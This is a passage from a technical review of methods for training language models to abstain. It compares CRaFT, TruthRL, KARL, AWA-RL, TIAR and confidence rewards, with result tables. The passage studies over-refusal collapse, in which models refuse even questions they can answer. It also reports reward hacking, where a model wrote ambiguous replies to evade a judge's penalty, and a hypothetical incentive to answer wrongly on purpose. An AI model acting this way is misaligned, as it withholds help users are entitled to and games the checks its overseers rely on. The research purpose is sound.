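A second inconsistency may have affected the data. In one description, the method discards only questions whose accuracy rose, but the printed algorithm also discards those whose accuracy stayed the same. The difference hardly matters for MMLU, where probabilities rarely stay exactly the same. On TriviaQA, accuracy cannot fall on a question the model got wrong in all ten responses, so the printed algorithm would discard every such question, even though these are the clearest cases for "I don't know".

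### What the rehearsal run found

After rehearsal on 1,000 questions, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had started below 0.5. This figure counts a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 the same as one from 0.20 to 0.90, so it does not mean that 69% of the "unknown" labels became wrong. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose on only 12% of the low-accuracy questions after rehearsal on 200 to 3,000 questions, and on 23% after rehearsal on 8,000.

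Some of the MMLU rises may not reflect better recall. By the same counts, accuracy rose on only 13% of the questions that began at 0.5 or above. A model that only became less confident would show this pattern, because its probabilities for right answers would rise where they had been low and fall where they had been high. Counting the questions that crossed the threshold would have been more informative, especially with a second measurement of the untrained model to show how many cross it by chance.

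The table separates the effects of CRaFT's two filters for Llama 3 8B. Each cell gives the share of right answers and then of wrong ones:

| Training data | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.8 / 33.1 | 66.8 / 33.2 |
| Labels from accuracy alone | 63.9 / 21.6 | 45.4 / 13.2 |
| With the certainty filter | 57.5 / 15.3 | 49.1 / 18.0 |
| With the rehearsal filter | 62.1 / 18.4 | 43.0 / 11.2 |
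| With both (CRaFT) | 53.3 / 9.6 | 43.5 / 10.9 |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a remedy for over-refusal, but the model gave fewer right answers when trained with CRaFT than when trained on labels based on accuracy alone, and it refused 37% of MMLU questions instead of 15%. Using only the rehearsal filter lowered the share of right answers for both models on all four test sets. If outdated labels were a major cause of over-refusal, removing them with this filter should have raised that share.

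CRaFT's main advantage is that it avoids many errors. On MMLU, with a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, it scores 43.7 points per 100 questions and the simpler labels score 42.3. With a penalty of three points, CRaFT scores 24.5 and the simpler labels score −0.9. This makes CRaFT attractive where errors do serious harm, although some of the benefit may come just from refusing more often.

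### Changes during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can change what a model answers far more than CRaFT's short rehearsal suggests. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three open models to answer factual questions without reasoning first, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They removed test questions that asked about the same facts as the training questions. Accuracy on Natural Questions was as follows:

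| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.5% | 25.4% | 23.7% |
| Direct preference optimization | 30.5% | 23.1% | 22.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% |

These figures give a minimum for how many labels changed. Llama failed 69.8% of the questions before reinforcement learning and 53.6% after it, so at least 23% of its failures must have become successes. The minimum is 18% for OLMo and 16% for Qwen. If a developer had labelled each question from one answer at temperature 0 before reinforcement learning, at least that share of the "unknown" labels would have been wrong afterwards. The net changes from supervised and preference training were small, but larger changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

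The researchers also sampled 128 responses to each failed question before training, to see which failures reinforcement learning would fix. The trained model answered correctly about 52% of the time when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of those responses, and about 84% of the time when it had appeared in 65 or more. Even when the right answer had never appeared, training fixed 6–13% of the failures.

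This is a problem for labels based on ten responses. A question with a true accuracy of 10% has a 35% chance of producing ten wrong responses, in which case it would count as unknown at any threshold. Yet after reinforcement learning, the model would answer about half of such questions correctly.

Most of these facts were probably in the models already. The trained models did as well in one or two attempts as the untrained ones did in 16 or 32, and the gap was much smaller with 256 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that training on rare facts helped models recall common facts they had previously missed, even though the two sets covered different kinds of facts.

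The effect seems to occur in large models too, since accuracy rose from 34.6% to 49.6% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. But reinforcement learning made almost no difference on the very hard questions in SimpleQA, where the three smaller models got only 4–5% right. "Unknown" labels on such questions should therefore stay accurate longer than those on ordinary ones. The reward in these experiments gave no credit for abstaining, and a reward that does may change the labels less.

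### Keeping labels up to date

The easiest remedy is to train briefly. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that most of the damage to a model's recall of known facts happens late in training, so a developer can stop when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks. This is harder when the training data mix many tasks, because accuracy on each may peak at a different time. Stopping early also doesn't help if the developer wants the gains in recall that come from reinforcement learning.

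A rehearsal run is meant to predict which labels will change. It requires measuring the whole question pool twice, which takes about 1.75 million responses for TriviaQA's 87,622 training questions. The rehearsal itself can be small, since CRaFT worked about as well on TriviaQA with 200 rehearsal questions as with 8,000. But the accuracy of the prediction depends on how closely the rehearsal resembles the real training. CRaFT's rehearsal contains no refusals, while Zhu and colleagues describe their final training data as containing four refusals for every answer.

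A developer can measure how fine-tuning changes what the model can answer, instead of predicting it, by relabelling between rounds of training. After each round, the developer samples new responses from the updated model and corrects the labels before continuing. With 10,000 questions and ten responses to each, a round requires 100,000 responses. Cheng and colleagues updated only the wrong answers in this way and left the labels unchanged.

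Relabelling can reinforce over-refusal, however. A model that has learned to abstain will decline some questions it could answer. If the grading program counts those refusals as failures, the questions stay labelled "unknown" and the next round trains the model to refuse them again. To prevent this, the developer has to insist on an answer when measuring what the model knows. If the model still refuses, the developer can instead measure a copy trained on the same answers without any refusals.

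Developers can relabel questions continuously during reinforcement learning, because it samples responses from the current model anyway. *KARL* uses each new group of responses to decide whether a question currently counts as answerable, and adjusts the reward accordingly. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) weights training examples by how well the model knows them, instead of dividing them into known and unknown, but these weights will also go out of date if a developer measures them only once.

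Zhu and colleagues compared rehearsal with fixed labels but not with relabelling, so their results don't show which of these remedies works best. For most developers, changing the order of training may be simpler than any of them. If they plan to use reinforcement learning to improve recall, they can finish it first, label the questions with the resulting model, and then train briefly on abstention. Labels made earlier would miss many facts that reinforcement learning makes available.

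Later training can undo honesty training. *SEAT* (2025) describes models that admitted ignorance about unfamiliar data but gave confident, invented answers after researchers fine-tuned them on a separate set of new facts. A developer who fine-tunes a model on new facts should retest whether the model admits ignorance, even on subjects the update did not cover.

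## Reinforcement learning rewards in place of fixed labels

A developer can also train a model to abstain without recording which answers it knows. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to a question several times, a grader scores the responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If a correct answer gains a point, a wrong answer loses a point, and an abstention scores zero, the model scores best by answering the questions it usually gets right and abstaining on the rest. The grader scores responses from the current version of the model, so the scores don't go out of date the way stored labels do.

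### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. GRPO draws a group of responses to one question, often eight, and calculates an advantage for each response from its reward *r*:

advantage = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It usually also includes a KL penalty, which discourages large departures from the model's original behaviour.

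Suppose a model gives six wrong answers and two abstentions to a question. Under a right-or-wrong reward (1 for a right answer, −1 for anything else), all eight get −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. On other questions it is rewarded for guessing right, so over time it stops abstaining.

A three-way reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The mean for the same group is then −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer about −0.58. The table adds three other groups of eight:

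| Group | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstentions | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| 8 abstentions | | 0 | |

An abstention has a positive advantage whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. The three-way reward therefore implies an accuracy threshold of 0.5, the same threshold the payoff rule gives when the penalty is one point.

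### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with this reward on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets, with and without documents, and scored them by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. One of their baselines was a form of R-Tuning with stored labels, which counted a question as unknown if none of 256 responses was right. The table shows averages over the four sets without documents, in percent:

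| Method | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: score | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1 | 53.1 | −20.9 | 22.7 | 61.4 | −38.7 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | −13.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | −1.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | −26.7 | 28.6 | 70.6 | −42.0 |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 31.0 | 20.5 | 10.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 5.7 |

The comparison between TruthRL and R-Tuning is unusually fair for Llama, because both versions declined a similar share of the questions (49% and 47%). TruthRL's share of right answers was 11 percentage points higher, and its share of wrong answers was 13 points lower. Part of the gain may come from better recall, since reinforcement learning with the right-or-wrong reward also raised the share of right answers. When Llama was given documents, TruthRL cut its wrong answers on CRAG from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised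 its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%.

TruthRL uses the same score for training and testing, which gives it an advantage over methods trained toward a different goal. If each wrong answer lost three points, Llama's average without documents would be −30.5 points per 100 questions, far worse than refusing every question. Even with a one-point penalty, both models scored slightly below zero on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four datasets.

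Wei and colleagues also tried adding their stored labels to the three-way reward, so that for a question labelled unknown, an abstention received 1 and any other response −1. With documents, this lowered Llama's average score from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels becoming outdated as the model changes, and GRPO's formula supports this explanation. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whether an abstention receives 0 or 1. The stored label therefore matters only when the model correctly answers a question labelled unknown, and then it trains the model against that answer.

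Refreshing the labels between rounds helped, but not reliably. Direct preference optimization with fixed pairs gave an average score of −10.1. With pairs rebuilt from the updated model after each round, the score rose to 12.6 in the third round and fell to −2.0 in the fourth. TruthRL also uses a different training algorithm, so the comparison does not show how much of its lead comes from up-to-date responses.

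### When the model stops answering

A group of eight abstentions gives no signal, because all the rewards are equal. If a model starts abstaining every time, the reward can't train it to answer again.

*KARL* reports that the three-way reward can push a model to abstain on every question. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions without documents or reasoning. Early in training, most of the groups that affected abstention contained only abstentions and wrong answers, so abstaining had a large positive advantage on many questions. The number of right answers fell, and with 64 questions per training step, the model soon abstained on everything. With larger batches, the model did not collapse completely but still lost many right answers.

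Keeping the abstention reward small does little to prevent a model from refusing too often. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a model that searches Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they added a reward of 0.05 for refusing, the model refused 99.9% of the questions and got none right. Answering had the higher expected reward whenever the model had more than a 5% chance of being right. But GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses to a question, so when a group has no right answers, a refusal reward of 0.05 produces the same advantages as a refusal reward of 1.

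Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain the collapse mathematically. They describe the decision to answer as a switch that is on with probability σ(*v*), where σ is the logistic function and training adjusts the number *v*. For a single question with its own switch, the rate at which *v* changes is

σ(*v*) · (1 − σ(*v*)) · [*m* − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)]

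Here *m* is the expected score for answering, *v*₀ is the original model's value and *β* is the strength of the KL penalty. Developers rely on that penalty to pull a model back towards its original behaviour, but the factor in front of the brackets multiplies both the reward and the penalty. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so both effects are 250 times weaker once the model has almost stopped answering.

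With a separate switch for each question, the model would still learn to answer what it knows, because *m* is positive there. The collapse that Che and colleagues analyse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- The decisions on different questions depend on the same few internal quantities, so that pressure from hard questions also affects easy ones.
- The model can choose to abstain during training.

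In their analysis, removing any one of these three conditions prevents the collapse. When all three hold, the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering, which will look like progress to a developer who watches only that number.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a mixture of easy and hard questions that met the first condition. The model's first token had to be either "answer" or "refuse", so they could directly read the probability that it would answer. On 500 easy questions outside the training set, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer these questions, the model still got 94–97% right. In a control run that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had caused the model to refuse easy ones. A single run with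 a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed into refusal within ten steps, but the model began answering again after more than 6,000.

The results in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* fit the first condition well. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two models on four-option medical questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying reward *a* for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's accuracy is above (1 + *a*)/2. Before training, without the option to abstain, Granite 2B got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen3 4B got 67.5%.

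| Abstention reward | Implied threshold | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the threshold passed its overall accuracy, above which answering every question loses points. Qwen's accuracy was above every threshold in the table, and its abstention rate showed no such jump. The test set had only about 100 questions, but Granite's jump is far too large to be chance.

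### Why some models did not collapse

Che and colleagues suggest two reasons why TruthRL and a related method, TIAR, could succeed with a three-way reward. The first is that answering every question may not have lost points on the questions used to train these methods, especially with documents in the prompt. The published figures for Llama on CRAG fit this explanation: with documents, the untrained model answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly. On Natural Questions without documents, the setting of the collapse in *KARL*, it answered 38.7% correctly and 55.3% incorrectly.

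This can't be the whole explanation. Without documents, Qwen gave many more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG, yet after TruthRL training it still answered about a third of the questions. Che and colleagues also warn that a model whose average reward rises over a short training run may still collapse.

The other reason is that both methods use a penalty of one point. Suppose a group of eight responses contains seven abstentions and one answer. After GRPO rescales the rewards, the answer's advantage is about +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is one point or nine. GRPO then trains the model to answer whenever its accuracy is above one half, even if the developer chose a nine-point penalty to set the threshold at 0.9. With a one-point penalty, the intended threshold is already one half, so the rescaling does no harm.

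Removing the rescaling, as He and colleagues proposed in 2026, addresses this distortion but not the collapse. The language models in Che and colleagues' main experiment collapsed even though their training algorithm does not rescale. Another common practice is to discard groups with identical rewards and sample replacements. This does not help either, because Che and colleagues prove that it leaves the average push from the reward unchanged for a given number of responses.

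### KARL and REIN

Several newer methods use the group itself to estimate whether the model can answer a question, and change the reward for abstaining to match. *KARL* counts a question as answerable if any of eight responses is right. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, use the same rule with 16 responses. The rewards are as follows:

| Group | Response | KARL | REIN |
|---|---|---|---|
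| At least one right answer | Right | +1 | +1 |
| | Abstention | −1 | −1 |
| | Wrong | −1 | 0 |
| No right answer | Abstention | +1 | +1 |
| | Wrong | −1 | 0 |

REIN combines this with separate rewards for a right answer, the correct format and an accurate "reflection", in which the model judges its own reasoning before giving a final answer.

KARL's reward does not prevent the collapse by itself. For six wrong answers and two abstentions, it gives the same advantages as the three-way reward, +1.73 and −0.58. The method therefore trains in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a right-or-wrong reward of 1 or 0, under which a group without right answers has no effect. In the second, all questions use KARL's reward. The results on Natural Questions, in percent, were:

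| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| Right-or-wrong | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Three-way | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 |

KARL gives more right answers than the three-way reward, but also more wrong ones. If each wrong answer loses one point, KARL scores 26.0 points per 100 questions for Llama, compared with 23.4 for the three-way reward, but only 2.1 for Qwen, compared with 6.8. If each wrong answer loses three points, the three-way reward scores higher for both models. *KARL* reports a clear win on both models because its reliability score penalizes frequent abstention more heavily.

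The first stage accounts for most of the difference. When Llama was trained with KARL's reward from the start, it got 36.0% right and abstained on 50.0%, similar to its results with the three-way reward. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining, and it didn't start again in the second stage because there were no abstentions left to reward.

Both methods are lenient because they require only one right response, and REIN's larger groups make it more lenient. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guesses randomly has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts.

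REIN still did well on such questions, perhaps because models often repeat the same wrong choice instead of making a new guess each time. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Llama 3.1 8B with REIN answered 95.0% of the questions and got 88.0% of those right. The ordinary chat version answered all of them and got 82.8% right. REIN cut wrong answers from 17.2% to 11.4% of all questions while slightly raising the number of right ones. Most of REIN's tests involve mathematics or reasoning, so they give little evidence about recalling facts. The reflection reward may also account for part of the gain.

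### AWA-RL

The method that Zhang, Fan and colleagues propose for search models, AWA-RL, makes the reward for refusing depend on how often the model can answer each question. They first measure the success rate *p* of a version of the model trained without abstention. The basic reward for refusing is then

1 − max(*p*, 0.05)^*γ*

where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The "courage factor" *γ* lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value makes refusing less attractive. With the best setting, *γ* = 0.2, refusing earns 0.13 on a question with a success rate of 0.5 and 0.45 on one with a success rate of 0.05. Answering pays if *p* is above 1 − *p*^0.2, which works out to about 0.25. The courage factor is therefore an accuracy threshold in another form, and this setting suits a penalty of only a third of a point.

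A second term corrects the reward when the model refuses too often or too rarely. The expected refusal rate is the average of the basic rewards in the batch, with a minimum of 0.05, and the excess is

*E* = (actual refusal rate − expected rate) / expected rate

If *E* is positive, the refusal reward falls towards −1 as *E* approaches its maximum, and if *E* is negative, the reward rises towards 1. For example, if the model should refuse 20% of the time but refuses 60%, the reward drops from 0.13 to about −0.43. Refusing then earns a lower reward than giving a wrong answer, which directly counteracts a collapse.

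The researchers tested AWA-RL on questions that require several searches, starting from a model that had already learned to search from 5,000 examples:

| Refusal reward | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL (*γ* = 0.2) | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

Compared with a fixed reward of 0, AWA-RL avoided about seven wrong answers for each right one it lost. Compared with a fixed reward of 0.2, its share of right answers was about four points higher, with nearly the same number of wrong ones. These results are good evidence for adjusting the reward to the question. They are also evidence for keeping a stored estimate of what the model knows, since Zhang and colleagues measure *p* before training and then correct only the batch's overall refusal rate.

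### TIAR

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep the three-way reward and change the advantage of an abstention after GRPO has calculated it:

new advantage = old advantage + *λ*(1 − 2*p̂*)

Here *p̂* is the share of right answers among the responses that do not abstain, and *λ* is 1 in the main experiments. In the group with five right answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions, the advantage of an abstention falls from −0.71 to −1.37. With six wrong answers and two abstentions, it rises from +1.73 to +2.73.

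TIAR's term 1 − 2*p̂* is the expected loss from answering, 1 − *p̂*, minus the expected gain, *p̂*. The three-way reward already makes abstaining better than answering by exactly this amount. TIAR counts the difference again, which strengthens the signal without moving the threshold from 0.5. It also strengthens the push towards abstention in the groups that cause the collapse. Training ran for only 20 steps on 656 questions, which is too short to show whether this matters in longer runs.

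The measured benefit is small. TIAR had a higher F1 score for abstention than the plain three-way reward on 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, a test with many ambiguous questions and false premises. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would score higher on at least 17 datasets about a third of the time by chance. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6% and 72.7%. Pan and colleagues ran each method once, and lowering *λ* to 0.3 sharply reduced both F1 and accuracy, so the differences may largely reflect chance. Their abstract reports that TIAR had the best F1 in five of six categories, but their discussion of the results identifies only three combinations of model and category in which it had the top score.

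### Rewards for confidence

A developer can avoid the choice between answering and abstaining during training by requiring the model to answer every question and report its confidence. An application then hides answers whose confidence is below its own threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, with a method called RLCR. In the notation of Wei and colleagues, who compare it with TruthRL, the reward is

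*r* = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while one given with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

If the model's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is highest when *c* = *p*. It then equals *p*², so the model also earns more reward by becoming more accurate. This incentive depends on the first term of the reward. With the Brier score alone, the expected loss of a well-calibrated model is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 at an accuracy of 0.3 and zero at an accuracy of 0. A model could then improve its score on hard questions by deliberately answering them wrongly and reporting zero confidence.

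Che and colleagues recommend a slightly larger weight on correctness than the 1 used in RLCR, which gives no incentive to improve when accuracy and confidence are both zero. They tried a weight of 2 on the question mixture that had caused the collapse. The share of questions on which the 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% of questions above the threshold and an accuracy of 94%. However, they measured confidence with a linear probe on the models' activations. Confidence stated in words may be harder to train, as Moon found.

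Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, combine a confidence penalty with abstention for models that answer from documents. Their measure of confidence is the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Before training, many of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on Natural Questions had a confidence above 0.8. CalibraRL's reward for an answer is

*r* = 2*y* − 1 − 0.5(*c* − *y*)²

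A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns about −1.41, compared with −1.05 at a confidence of 0.3.

The reward for abstaining depends on the numbers of right and wrong answers in the same group. The method treats every possible accuracy as equally likely at first, then updates on those answers. If *q* is the resulting probability that the model's accuracy is below 0.5, an abstention earns 0.5(2*q* − 1). After one wrong answer and no right ones, *q* is 0.75 and the reward is 0.25. After six wrong answers and no right ones, *q* is 0.99 and the reward is 0.49. Unlike TIAR's *p̂*, which is zero in both cases, *q* reflects how little evidence a single answer provides.

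Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that CalibraRL reduced expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 30.8% across two models and three datasets. A group consisting entirely of abstentions still gives no training signal, so the method does not remove the final stage of a collapse. Users can't see the confidence score or apply their own thresholds to it unless the developer exposes it.

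### What still has to be labelled

Reinforcement learning removes the need to label each question "known" or "unknown", but it still requires reference answers and a reliable grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a rule-based grader, the model gave no right answers and abstained on about 96% of the questions. If a grader rejects right answers, the model earns more reward by abstaining, even on questions it can answer. The same grading errors would produce false "unknown" labels in a fixed dataset.

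Reinforcement learning also lets the model exploit the grader. *KARL* found that when a judge had to sort responses into right, wrong and abstaining, the model learned to write ambiguous ones. The judge could count such a response as right if it contained the answer and as an abstention otherwise, so the model avoided the penalty for wrong answers. *KARL* therefore searched for phrases such as "I don't know" first and sent only the other responses to the judge.

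The developer still sets the threshold through the reward values. With a three-way reward, the threshold is 0.5, even if nobody chose it deliberately. The success rate of a group of responses is also a knowledge label, although the training program discards it after one use. It has the same sampling errors as any label based on a few responses. When *KARL* reduced its groups from eight responses to four, Llama's correct answers fell from 42.7% to 32.2%. Groups of 16 brought no gain over groups of eight.

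Choosing the training questions also requires some knowledge of the model. *KARL* worked about equally well on an ordinary set and on a set where the original model was right only 10% of the time. After training on a set where the original model was right 90% of the time, the model abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong. Building these sets required sampling ten responses to each question, the same work a developer would do for fixed labels.

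Finally, a reward can only reinforce abstentions that occur. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite 2B almost never abstained before training, and with an abstention reward of −0.25 it never abstained afterwards. Jha and colleagues solved this by first fine-tuning the model on data in which 30% of the targets, chosen at random, were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. Using R-Tuning's labels for the initial fine-tuning gave worse results, with 21% right and 34% wrong. But those labels had made the model abstain about twice as often before reinforcement learning began, so the comparison does not show that random labels are better.

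The prompt affects whether a model abstains at all. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. In one experiment, only half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers tested the model without that instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

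The model had probably refused so rarely without the instruction that the reward had little to reinforce. It had learned to refuse when told it could, but not to recognize by itself when it should. Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, which the developer can add to every conversation. A developer who wants the model to abstain without the instruction should test that separately, and may need to fine-tune on refusals that don't include it before starting reinforcement learning.
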